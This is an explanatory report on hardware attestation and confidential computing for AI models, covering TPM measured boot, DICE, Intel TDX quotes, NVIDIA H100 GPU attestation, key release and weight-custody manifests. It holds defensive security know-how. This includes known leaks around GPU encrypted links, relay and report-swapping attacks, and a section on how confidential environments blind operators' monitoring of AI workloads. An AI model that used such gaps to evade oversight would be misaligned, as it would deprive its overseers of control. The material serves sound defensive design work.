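# Security standards for AI models and the hardware that vouches for them

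## Why trust in an AI system is being anchored in hardware

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which a computer combines with a user's input to produce an answer. Anyone who copies the file has the model, and anyone who controls the computer can ordinarily read or change the weights and read what users send. Model owners and users therefore often want evidence about a machine that someone else controls. Attestation provides this evidence. A chip in the machine holds a record of the software that has started there and signs it with a key that the software cannot access. A party elsewhere then checks the signature and the record. Security standards specify what this hardware must do and how an assessor can verify that it does.

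Demand for this evidence has grown because models are expensive and often run on rented machines. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual weakness of a rented data centre. Clouds encrypt data on disk and on the network but decrypt it for processing, when the provider's own privileged software could read it. A manufacturer that sells a device with a model inside may also want to stop the buyer from extracting the model, which *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) lists as a typical use of attestation. Users also worry about what happens to a medical record or a trade secret once they have sent it to a model. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), customers no longer accept that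 a cloud operator alone should be responsible for securing the hardware. The group offers no survey to support this claim, and as an industry consortium that writes specifications for security chips, it has an interest in hardware-based solutions.

### A check that starts below the operating system

A machine's software cannot reliably report whether the machine is secure if an attacker has already taken it over. As Osborn and Challener (2013) write in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, "software cannot effectively verify itself." Their example is antivirus software on a PC, which malware running with the same privileges can switch off. Malware can also settle in the firmware or the bootloader (the code that runs before the operating system), where antivirus programs rarely look.

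A checking program reads files and sends its report through the operating system, so a compromised operating system can give it clean copies of the files or replace the report. A second program that checks the first has the same problem. The chain of checks has to end at a component that everyone assumes behaves correctly, which engineers call the root of trust. In practice it is hardware, or code that nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory.

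The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025) states that a root of trust cannot create meaningful evidence about itself. Someone else, usually the manufacturer, has to vouch for it by issuing a certificate for the signing key inside the chip. Hardware attestation therefore moves trust from the operator of a machine to the maker of its chips and the factory that installs their keys. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the key installation process can forge evidence. The advantage is that the trusted part is much smaller than an operating system and much harder for the person renting out the machine to change.

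### Measuring a boot, step by step

A computer starts in stages. Firmware loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. In measured boot, each stage computes and records a cryptographic hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash. The recorded hash of code, configuration or data is called a measurement.

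The measurements must be stored where later software cannot edit them. On PCs and many servers, they are stored in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Its designers wanted it to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it a passive chip that only responds to commands. Segall notes in *TPM 101*, a set of course slides, that the chip cannot observe anything outside itself. The first firmware must do the measuring, while the TPM stores and signs the results. A flaw in that firmware can therefore make the measurements unreliable even when the TPM works correctly.

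Software cannot write a chosen value into the TPM's measurement registers. It can only extend them. If a register starts at R(0), then each new measurement m updates it by the rule

R(i+1) = hash(R(i), m)

where the chip joins the old value and the new measurement end to end and hashes the result. A toy version shows the effect. Replace the hash with simple arithmetic: multiply the old value by 17, add m, and keep the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the approved bootloader, kernel and model-serving program have the measurements 12, 40 and 9.

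| Boot | Start | After first component | After second | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: 12, 40, 9 | 0 | 12 | 42 | 16 |
| Bootloader altered: 13, 40, 9 | 0 | 13 | 59 | 2 |
| First two in the wrong order: 40, 12, 9 | 0 | 40 | 86 | 57 |

In the second row, only the bootloader was altered, but every later value also differs. The altered bootloader now controls the machine and can record false measurements of whatever it loads next. It cannot remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded it before the bootloader ran.

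In the toy arithmetic, after reaching 59, the attacker could report a last measurement of 23 instead of 9 and still get the approved value, 16. A sound hash function makes finding such a number computationally infeasible. Early TPMs depended on one hash function, SHA-1. By 2013, Osborn and Challener report, published attacks had cut the estimated work of finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash from 2^80 operations to about 2^61.5. That was one reason for the redesigned TPM 2.0, which lets manufacturers change algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) explains that the March 2026 version of TPM 2.0 adds attestation signatures that should resist quantum computers.

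In secure boot, the firmware checks the bootloader's signature and runs the bootloader only if the signature is valid. Measured boot only keeps a record, so it protects a machine only if someone acts on that record. One way to do so is to seal a key, so that the TPM releases it only when the registers hold an approved value. Microsoft's BitLocker does this with the key to a PC's disk, so if malware alters the bootloader, the disk stays locked.

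Devices too small or cheap for a TPM can use the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines. The manufacturer gives each device a unique secret. At every reset the engine measures the first code due to run and computes

device identity = HMAC(device secret, hash(first code))

where HMAC is a hash that takes a secret key. (A plain hash of the two values joined together is also allowed.) The engine then blocks access to the secret, wipes any traces of it from memory, and hands the resulting identity to the code. If malware has replaced that code, it receives a different identity and cannot pass for the healthy device. A legitimate security patch changes the identity as well, so the manufacturer has to keep track of which identities are good. Updates to the engine itself are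 not part of the calculation, and customers have to take those on trust.

### Protecting a program while it runs

A measured boot can confirm that a rented server started the expected operating system, but it does not prevent the server's operator from reading the memory. Preventing this requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), commonly called a secure enclave, which is an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and decrypts it only for computation inside the TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested TEE. Attestation is necessary because, without a signed statement from the hardware, a customer cannot tell a real TEE from a program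 that imitates one.

Some TEEs hold only a small program, but a confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual machine, with its own operating system, inside the TEE, so the host that launches it should not be able to read or alter it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way. Confidential virtual machines suit AI because an owner can move existing model-serving software into one with few changes, but the customer then has to trust a complete guest operating system.

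Sources differ on how strong the isolation is. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* says that code outside the TEE can't read or tamper with the data inside. Bartock and colleagues more cautiously promise protection "under normal operation" and on a patched platform whose configuration the customer has verified. The cautious claim is more reliable, since even the Trusted Computing Group, which promotes the technology, concedes that a malicious host can use side channels (indirect traces such as timing) to infer or influence what an enclave does.

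### Who checks the evidence

Each chip maker has its own format for signed measurements, and for years each had its own vocabulary too. Birkholz and colleagues wrote the RATS architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet protocols, to establish a shared vocabulary for the parts of the process. A NIST prototype shows how those parts fit together in a system where a confidential virtual machine must pass verification before it receives the key to an encrypted model.

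| Role | What it does | In the NIST prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Collects measurements and signs them as evidence | A confidential virtual machine on an Intel processor |
| Verifier | Checks evidence and issues a result | Intel Trust Authority, an online service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A key broker, which releases the decryption key or refuses |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | Intel, as manufacturer |
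| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that an approved system should show | Whoever writes the key broker's release policy |

The virtual machine first generates a pair of encryption keys and includes the public key in its evidence. It sends the evidence to the verifier, receives a signed token, and presents the token to the key broker. The broker compares the values in the token with its reference values, the measurements it expects from an approved system. If they match, it fetches the model's key from a separate key store, which applies its own policy, and encrypts it so that only the holder of the matching private key can open it.

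Intel appears three times in that table and also wrote the key broker's software. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, distinguishes two kinds of trust that such an arrangement mixes. A customer may trust only a chip maker's certificates, or may also trust an online service run by the chip maker or the cloud provider. The draft does not rank one above the other, but it calls for every deployment to disclose which it uses. A hospital that rents the machine and accepts its provider's word can use either, but a patient who never chose the provider has more reason to want trust limited to the chip maker's certificates.

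An attacker could also record a healthy machine's signed statement and replay it after breaking in. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once, and the attester includes it in what it signs. If the right number comes back, the signature must be newer than the request. This is called attestation freshness, but it applies to the signature and not necessarily to the measurements. A TPM that signs today's nonce may be signing measurements from a boot three months ago, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that the verifier cannot detect this gap from the nonce alone.

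Spina and colleagues observe that most current practice checks a machine once, typically at boot, and would miss unauthorised code that arrived later. For a server that runs for months, that gap can matter more than replay. They propose repeatedly collecting evidence from the running system, by default every 60 seconds. This evidence consists of hashes of critical kernel tables, the list of loaded modules, new processes and outgoing connections. They admit that an attacker who stays within the expected pattern of activity will not trigger an alarm.

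### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Somebody who hears that a company runs an "attested AI model" could take it to mean any of these:

- this machine runs approved software;
- these are the approved weights;
- this model behaves acceptably.

The Trusted Computing Group defines attestation as establishing that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. People still decide which software is approved. A hash identifies a program exactly but carries no information about its quality. If a government forced a cloud provider to install a sabotaged build and list it as approved, the measurements would still match. The Trusted Computing Group therefore argues that a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit, or to published code that outsiders can inspect.

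Attestation covers the second claim only if someone measures the weights, and the usual boot measurements leave them out because the serving program loads them later as data. The files can exceed 100 gigabytes, and Spina and colleagues consider hashing them at every boot too slow. They propose authenticated encryption instead, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the encrypted file, and they call the assurance equivalent to hashing. That is roughly true for the owner who encrypted the weights. But successful decryption shows a customer only that someone with the key prepared the file, and that person could have prepared a different model. The customer needs a hash of the weights in the signed evidence and a trustworthy reference value to compare it with. The draft recommends recording the hash. The check covers only the moment of loading, however, and researchers have shown that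 an attacker can change single bits of a model already in a graphics processor's memory.

Measuring files cannot establish the third claim. A model with exactly the approved weights can still give dangerous answers, because its training data was poisoned before approval or because a user has found a prompt that gets around its instructions. Spina and colleagues say that infrastructure attestation can't address either problem. They would hash the files that hold a model's safety instructions and content filters. This is worth doing because it shows that a filter is installed, but it doesn't show whether the filter works. For shifts in a model's outputs, they provide only a connection point for outside monitoring tools and leave the format of the tools' evidence to a later revision. Evidence about behaviour must come from testing the model. Hardware can at most help to show that a particular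 test was run on particular weights.

The word "attestation" adds to the confusion because it has several definitions. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page of its AI security guide, first describes TEEs and then defines attestation as technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A reader could easily conclude that the TEE provides that assurance. NIST has two definitions, which the Trusted Computing Group (2024) sets side by side. In one, attestation is a digital signature over measurements that hardware stores securely. In the other, it is a statement, based on a decision, that "fulfillment of specified requirements has been demonstrated." A chip can produce the signature, but the statement depends on having requirements and someone to decide whether they have been met.

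### What a standard adds

A security standard supplies the second kind. It has requirements precise enough that a product can fail them, conformance tests that show whether the product meets them, and an assessor, ideally independent of the maker, who runs the tests and signs the result. DICE, for example, requires that any attempt to read the device secret while a device's debug port is enabled either fail or return an unrelated value. A laboratory can test this by enabling the port and trying to read the secret.

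TPMs already have both security requirements and a scheme for evaluating chips against them. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) sets out the requirements in the format used by Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate security products. A buyer can rely on one evaluation of a chip instead of repeating it.

A certificate shows only that a product meets the specified requirements. The DICE specification tightly controls access to the device secret but leaves protection of the derived identity almost entirely to the manufacturer, while warning that a device that leaks this identity may be open to impersonation. A product could therefore meet every requirement and still leak it. Anyone who reads a certificate needs to know the threat model behind the requirements, including which attackers it considers and which of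 their capabilities it leaves out.

The documents also differ considerably in standing. The TPM specification became an international standard in 2015, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page. The RATS architecture is informational. It defines roles and terms but no concrete protocol, so there may be little to test when a product uses its terms. A common format for reference values was still an IETF draft in 2026. The NIST prototype and the MITRE framework were published as drafts for comment in May 2026. The framework's guidance on attesting graphics processors, where most of an AI model's computation happens, is informative only, because the vendors' designs are still changing.

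## An attested language model on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100

A large language model does most of its computation on a GPU, a processor that carries out thousands of simple calculations in parallel. A server that runs such a model therefore has to provide evidence about both its CPU and its GPU, which usually come from different manufacturers. Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to offer it to a hospital on a cloud provider's server. The server has an Intel Xeon processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

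*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic, describes what the model owner, the user and the operator each want. The model owner wants to keep the weights and architecture secret, and to know that only a program it has authorised can decrypt them. The user wants nobody else to read the prompts and answers, and ideally wants to be able to check where the program sends them. The operator wants to show both of them that it has no access. Encryption alone cannot meet these needs, because computing on encrypted data is still too slow for large models. The weights and prompts therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the design tries to confine them to two chips that the operator owns but cannot look inside.

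### Launching and measuring the virtual machine

To prepare the host, the cloud provider enables TDX in the server's firmware, switches the GPU to confidential mode (which takes effect at the GPU's next reset) and loads the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected mode of the processor. The hypervisor, the host program that manages virtual machines, must then use this module to create a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor supplies the first pages of memory, which usually contain the virtual machine's firmware. The module hashes these pages into a register named MRTD and locks the register before the machine starts.

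The firmware then loads the kernel, and the kernel loads the rest of the image that the model owner approved. The software records these later stages in four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, which, like the registers in a TPM, it can extend but not overwrite.

To turn the registers into evidence, a program inside the virtual machine requests a TDREPORT from the module. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists the fields that a verifier can use, including all five registers, a measurement of the TDX module and a flag for debug mode. In debug mode the host can read the virtual machine's private memory, so a verifier has to reject a machine with that flag set even if every measurement matches. The report also has 64 bytes that the requesting program can fill with any data, such as a nonce, a public key or a hash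 of something longer.

The processor protects the TDREPORT with a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key. That key never leaves the processor, so a verifier elsewhere cannot check the code. An Intel program on the same server, the quoting enclave, therefore converts the report into something that outsiders can check:

1. The quoting enclave receives the TDREPORT and has the processor confirm the authentication code.
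2. It signs the report's contents with a private key, which produces the quote.
3. Another Intel enclave certifies the quoting enclave's key, and a certificate from Intel vouches for that enclave's own key on this particular processor.
4. The verifier follows the signatures back to Intel's root certificate.

Both enclaves run inside SGX, an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. TDX uses SGX for remote attestation, so Lenovo Press tells administrators to enable SGX when they set up TDX.

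### Why the processor's signature is not enough

The quote covers the processor and the virtual machine's memory, but not the H100. The weights and the prompt must be readable in the GPU's memory while it computes, and they reach it over PCIe, a connection that an operator with physical access can tap. The operator also chooses which GPU to attach. If it attached one with confidential mode off, its administrators could read the GPU's memory through the host, and Intel's quote could look the same.

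Red Hat (2026) gives four conditions for bringing a GPU inside the processor's trust boundary. The GPU must support confidential computing, the operator must start it in that mode, the link to the processor must be secure, and someone must attest the GPU before using it. The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing for both code and data.

NVIDIA has published only parts of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from NVIDIA's papers, patents and talks, and from monitoring code the team added to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) extends that work and changes some of its conclusions. Both teams, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, ran their tests on a server with AMD processors. Their findings about the GPU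 should carry over to an Intel host, but they did not test TDX.

### The GPU's own identity and report

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each H100 during manufacturing and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret in its fuses with measurements of its firmware to derive a separate attestation key, much as DICE derives a device's identity from the first code it runs. The identity key certifies the attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports.

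A verifier inside the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the other certificates have been revoked. It then requests the report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares them with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and firmware. The company that makes the chip therefore also certifies its key and decides which measurements are acceptable.

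According to NVIDIA's 2024 release notes, the driver accepts no work in full confidential mode until the user or the attestation software marks the GPU as ready. A developer mode sets this mark automatically, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation. An application that checked only this mark could therefore send its data to a GPU that would fail attestation.

Some of the process is still known only by inference. NVIDIA engineers said in a talk that one security processor on the GPU signs the reports, but according to the company's patents, a different one does. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security because both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Nobody outside NVIDIA can fully trace how one processor hands over to the other during startup, because the handover happens inside the chip.

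### The encrypted link, and what leaks around it

While the driver starts, it agrees on a master secret with the GPU. They derive 44 keys from that secret, 32 of them for the engines that copy data in and out. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the host can also see. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside a protected region, which can take up about 90% of the GPU's memory. Answers travel back the same way under different keys. Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every transfer, so an old message fails verification if the operator replays it.

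NVIDIA does not encrypt the H100's own memory. The memory shares a package with the processor, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the wiring. Instead, a firewall blocks access from the host. To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues made about 4.2 million reads, covering the GPU's 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what they all do.

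The researchers also found leaks around the encrypted data:

- The commands that the driver sends to the GPU are encrypted, but the queue headers are not. An attacker on the host could see when commands run, and might repeat, reorder or drop some by changing the queue's pointers. The table that locates these queues begins with its own address, so the attacker can find it by scanning memory for a page that starts that way.
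- Across 4,394 memory transfers, large ones took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size.
- The signals that report when the GPU has finished erasing memory have no protection, so an attacker could tamper with them.

The two papers classify one weakness differently. An attacker can alter the unprotected queue of the GPU's security processor and point it to other commands. In 2025 the researchers classed this as denial of service, because the GPU rejects commands without a valid signature. In 2026 they classed it as a partial loss of integrity. The slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* conclude that the design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it." Neither paper reports that anyone recovered weights or prompts through any of these leaks.

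That conclusion has an important gap because weights and prompts pass through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. Gu and colleagues could see CUDA fetch encryption keys and call encryption functions, but they label their account of what happens next as speculation and rate the security of this path as unknown. The model owner therefore has to trust NVIDIA about the most important path. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

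### Tying two reports to one machine

A customer who checks both chips could still be deceived about whether they work together. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues at Intel and NVIDIA explain that the two companies' trusted environments are independent and that customers originally had to use two attestation services. Using a combined service is more convenient. Intel's combined service collects evidence from the virtual machine and the GPU independently, checks the TDX quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA.

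Suppose the operator gives the hospital's virtual machine a GPU that the operator can read, and has a genuine H100 in another rack. If the operator can include the genuine H100's report in the evidence, both signatures are valid and the weights go to the wrong GPU. A shared nonce does not prevent this, because the operator can pass the nonce to the other machine and get a fresh report. The section on TEE.fail and DDRop describes an attack in which researchers used borrowed GPU reports.

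The evidence has to show that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of the virtual machine's encrypted link. The driver is well placed to check this, because it negotiated the link's keys. The virtual machine could then put the result in the 64 free bytes of its TDREPORT:

report data = hash(nonce, virtual machine's public key, GPU report)

Intel's signature would now also cover the GPU's report, so nobody could swap the report afterwards. But the hash shows only that this virtual machine accepted the report. The code in the approved image determines how well the machine checks the report before accepting it, so the binding is only as reliable as that code and the quote that measures it.

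The draft by Kostal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a common format for such composite results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It includes an optional field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true," "false" or "unknown." The draft does not prescribe a test that a verifier must pass before it reports "true," so whoever runs a key broker that relies on the field needs to know how its verifier arrived at the value.

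The draft's sample result, which uses made-up data, also shows why a broker should check more than the overall status. That status is "affirming," even though the entry for the Intel platform is marked out of date with two security advisories and two parts of the GPU have no matching reference values. A broker that checked only the overall status would release the key.

The format also assumes that the set of devices never changes after launch and that GPUs do not share secrets directly with each other. Adding a GPU later would require a new attestation. The second assumption is harder to satisfy, because owners split large models across several GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results.

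### From key release to the first answer

Once both reports are ready, the sequence in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* resembles that of the NIST prototype, except that the evidence also covers the GPU. After the key broker releases the model's key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory, copies them to the GPU over the encrypted link and starts accepting requests. Before any of this can work, the owner has to register the approved image's hash and write down the conditions for releasing the key. The Weight Custody Manifest, one of the two specifications in the next section, offers a format for those conditions.

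Where the key is stored matters as much as the attestation. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone who took over the model owner's administrator account could edit the release policy there and decrypt the weights without attacking either chip. The owner can instead run a key service on its own machines, but must then build it securely and check attestation correctly itself. Running the key service inside the trusted environment keeps the key there from the start, but this is harder to engineer, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

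The hospital can now send its first prompt, protected in one of two ways. Its software can check the attestation itself and encrypt the prompt with a public key from the signed evidence, so that only the virtual machine can read it. Or the software can open an ordinary secure connection to the cloud provider, which decrypts the prompt and passes it to the virtual machine. The weights are equally safe either way, but the second method lets the cloud provider read the medical record in the prompt. A vendor could describe either method as confidential inference, so a hospital should ask where the prompt is decrypted.

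### The cost in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives the most detailed figures for a recent system. NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX, once with confidential computing on and once with it off. The table shows how much confidential computing reduced throughput per GPU. Every answer in the test was 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

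| Simultaneous requests | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The average performance loss across the fourteen settings was about 3.9%, and only two settings reached the 98% of normal performance claimed in the headline. The loss is still small for most users. NVIDIA attributes it mainly to the extra work of encrypting and submitting each task to the GPU, which affects small tasks more, and to slower transfers between processor and GPU. Attestation normally happens once at startup and does not slow individual requests.

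NVIDIA produced these figures by testing its own product on one model, with serving software it had helped tune for confidential mode. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but gives no figures. The B300 is also newer than the H100, so the results do not show what the hospital in the example would experience.

### Newer chips and older ones

The H100's main limitation is its 80 gigabytes of memory, of which about 72 would be protected at the 90% share. At one byte per parameter, Qwen 3.5 needs nearly 400 gigabytes for its weights alone. NVIDIA's standard confidential mode for this generation assigns one GPU to each virtual machine. A later mode allows several, but it leaves NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, unencrypted to preserve performance. The owner of a model too large for one GPU therefore has to accept that someone with access to those connections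 could observe the traffic.

The next GPU generation, Blackwell, removes much of this problem. NVIDIA states that its HGX B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. For Rubin, the third generation with the feature, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection across a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at close to normal speed. It gives no measurements to support the speed claim.

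Trusted I/O has arrived more slowly. It would let an attested GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, without the staging buffer where researchers found leaks. Intel offers it on Xeon 6 processors as TDX Connect and expected operating systems and devices to be ready for it in late 2025. Gu and colleagues found in the release notes for NVIDIA's 590 driver that GPUs from both the H100's generation and Blackwell still used staging buffers. Linux gained initial support for encrypting the PCIe link in February 2026, with more to follow.

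Intel is retiring the technology that signs TDX quotes. In October 2026 it announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors will be the last Xeons with SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s and focus on TDX. The H100 server is not immediately affected, but later Xeons will need another way to turn a TDREPORT into a quote. Verifiers and key brokers that rely on signatures from an SGX enclave will also have to change.

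Many AI chips have no comparable protection. NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, never got the full feature. Researchers have explored designs for other kinds of accelerator, but these haven't become standard products. Buyers of AMD's or Google's AI chips can check the exact chip model against Red Hat's four conditions. If a chip doesn't meet them, an operator can still reserve it for one confidential virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

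### Who must still be trusted

The model owner and the hospital now rely much less on the cloud provider and more on Intel and NVIDIA. Anyone who stole the keys at the top of either company's certificate chain could vouch for fake chips, and a flaw planted in the firmware before signing would pass every check. The security firm CENSUS tested TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud in 2025 and found that the attestation largely worked as expected. It also found that quote signing concentrates trust in the vendors, and that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware the checks depend on. A second verification service would not solve this, because it would rely on the same certificates.

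The chipmakers' role continues after the sale. When Intel fixes a vulnerability in the trusted components, it starts a process that its *Platform Security Guidance* calls a TCB Recovery. Operators then have to install the new components before attestation can show that a machine is up to date. Other problems are for the author of the image to handle. In April 2026, researchers showed that a malicious host could infer data from TDX machines by watching patterns of memory use. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that carefully written software inside the machine can prevent this.

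The hospital also has to trust whoever built the image, which in NVIDIA's arrangement is the model owner. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says the system does not protect against a malicious image or an application that logs what users send. If the approved image copied every prompt to the model owner, it would still pass attestation. NVIDIA argues that the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules. It suggests source review or an outside audit for more sensitive deployments.

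Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want every party to be able to inspect the source code and to have some assurance that the finished image matches it. A reproducible build is one way to provide this, since anyone can compile the code and get an identical image. The parties can also compare the image with the code using analysis tools, or use an image that a third party or an open-source project has already built and checked. Their rule is better for medical records, because a signature shows only who approved the software. But it takes more work. In a reproducible build, for example, every step from compiler to finished image has to give the same result each time. The owner must also withdraw approval from old images. Otherwise an attacker can start an old image that has a known flaw, pass attestation, and use the flaw to take the key.

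### Keeping the operator out also limits monitoring

Any system that hides a workload from its operator also hides misuse. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the hardware disables debugging tools inside the trusted environment, "making it impossible to monitor or alter execution." In confidential mode, NVIDIA's firewall blocks even the company's own performance-analysis tools, and NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies a virtual machine without remote login or an administrator's command line. A cloud provider could therefore host a stolen model, or one being used to attack other computers, without being able to see what it is doing. Providers also have their own safety to consider. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* includes their fear of malicious code in a customer's software among the problems that confidential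 computing has to address.

One reply is that the operator can still control the machine from outside by blocking its network, refusing to launch it or turning off the power. These controls can stop a workload that somebody has reported, but they do little to help the operator discover one. The model owner can see more because it can log every use of the decryption key. Those logs show when and where the model was started, but not what people asked it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine needs it.

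To monitor the prompts themselves, the parties have to put the monitor inside the image. They could agree on a filter that sends an alarm without the text that triggered it, and attestation would show that the image contained that filter. But users want to inspect everything that handles their data, and a filter that everyone can inspect is easier to evade. The owner could deliver the filter's rules encrypted, as it does the weights, but then the hospital could not check what the filter reports. The hardware does not force a model owner to include a filter, but the cloud provider can require one. The image is normally not secret, so the provider can read it before launch and refuse to run it if it lacks the required monitoring.

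## Two open specifications: Weight Custody Manifest and TRACE

In the hospital example, the key broker needed written conditions for releasing the model's key, and the hospital would want a record of what the machine did with patients' data afterwards. Two specifications from 2026 offer open formats for these documents. The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) covers the decision, made before a model starts, about whether a particular machine may decrypt its weights. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) covers the record of a run. It is aimed mainly at AI agents, in which a model chooses its own steps and carries them out with tools such as databases or email. Both come from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, and launched as previews ahead of version 1.0.

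### Conditions for decrypting weights on a customer's machine

In the example so far, a cloud provider has run the hospital's server. WCM addresses a harder case, where the hospital insists on running the model on its own machines and the builder has to hand over the weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that AI labs face such requests from customers, including some that use sovereign clouds, which keep computing within one country's legal borders. Once the weights leave the builder's servers, the builder has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that "WCM protects the model from the customer." But the customer owns the hardware and can open the case.

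Under WCM, the weights stay encrypted and come with a manifest, whose contents Siddique describes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may use them, and specifies what evidence the machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, which runs the key broker, both sign it.

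The manifest needs two signatures, so neither party can loosen the written conditions alone. This also reduces the risk, described in the previous section, that someone who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the release policy. But the custodian still runs the broker. A dishonest custodian could ignore the manifest and hand out the key, so the builder has to trust the custodian or ask for attestation of the broker too.

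A publisher's signature on a model file shows who released the file, but not whether a given machine may unlock it today. WCM optionally links to OpenSSF Model Signing, an open scheme for such signatures, so that the manifest and the signature refer to the same weights.

### From the challenge to the sealed key

The exchange works like the key release in the NIST prototype, with the broker supplying a single-use challenge as the nonce. The machine's evidence covers the challenge, the measurement of the serving software and a temporary public key, and it includes GPU evidence if the manifest requires it. The broker makes the usual checks on signatures, certificates and revocation, and also confirms that it has approved this manifest and that the measurement is on the manifest's list. If every check succeeds, the broker seals the model's key by encrypting it with the temporary public key.

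The temporary key protects against a relay. Suppose the hospital has one healthy machine and one it has modified to copy the weights. The modified machine could forward the broker's challenge to the healthy one and send back the healthy machine's evidence, which would be genuine and fresh. But that evidence contains the healthy machine's public key, so the modified machine could not open the sealed key it received.

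The manifest needs similar protection. A customer could write a manifest that approves its own modified software, create two signing keys and sign it with both, and the signatures would be valid. The broker therefore has to pin the manifest, which means storing the identity of the one that the real builder and custodian agreed on and refusing any other.

The approved program, like any attested image, may still be badly designed. In the Agentic AI Foundation article, Siddique therefore calls for reviewing the serving program for any function that could export the weights or keys.

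### A request with one changed measurement

OPAQUE publishes a small example that anyone can run. It creates a manifest, signs it with a builder's key and a custodian's key, verifies both signatures and pins the manifest at the broker. It then makes two requests for the model's key. Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of OPAQUE's software kit and got these results:

| | First request | Second request |
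|---|---|---|
| Manifest | Pinned, both signatures valid | The same manifest |
| Challenge | Fresh | Fresh |
| Serving measurement | On the approved list | Not on the list |
| Key released | True | False |
| Reason for refusal | None | `measurement not in accepted_measurements` |

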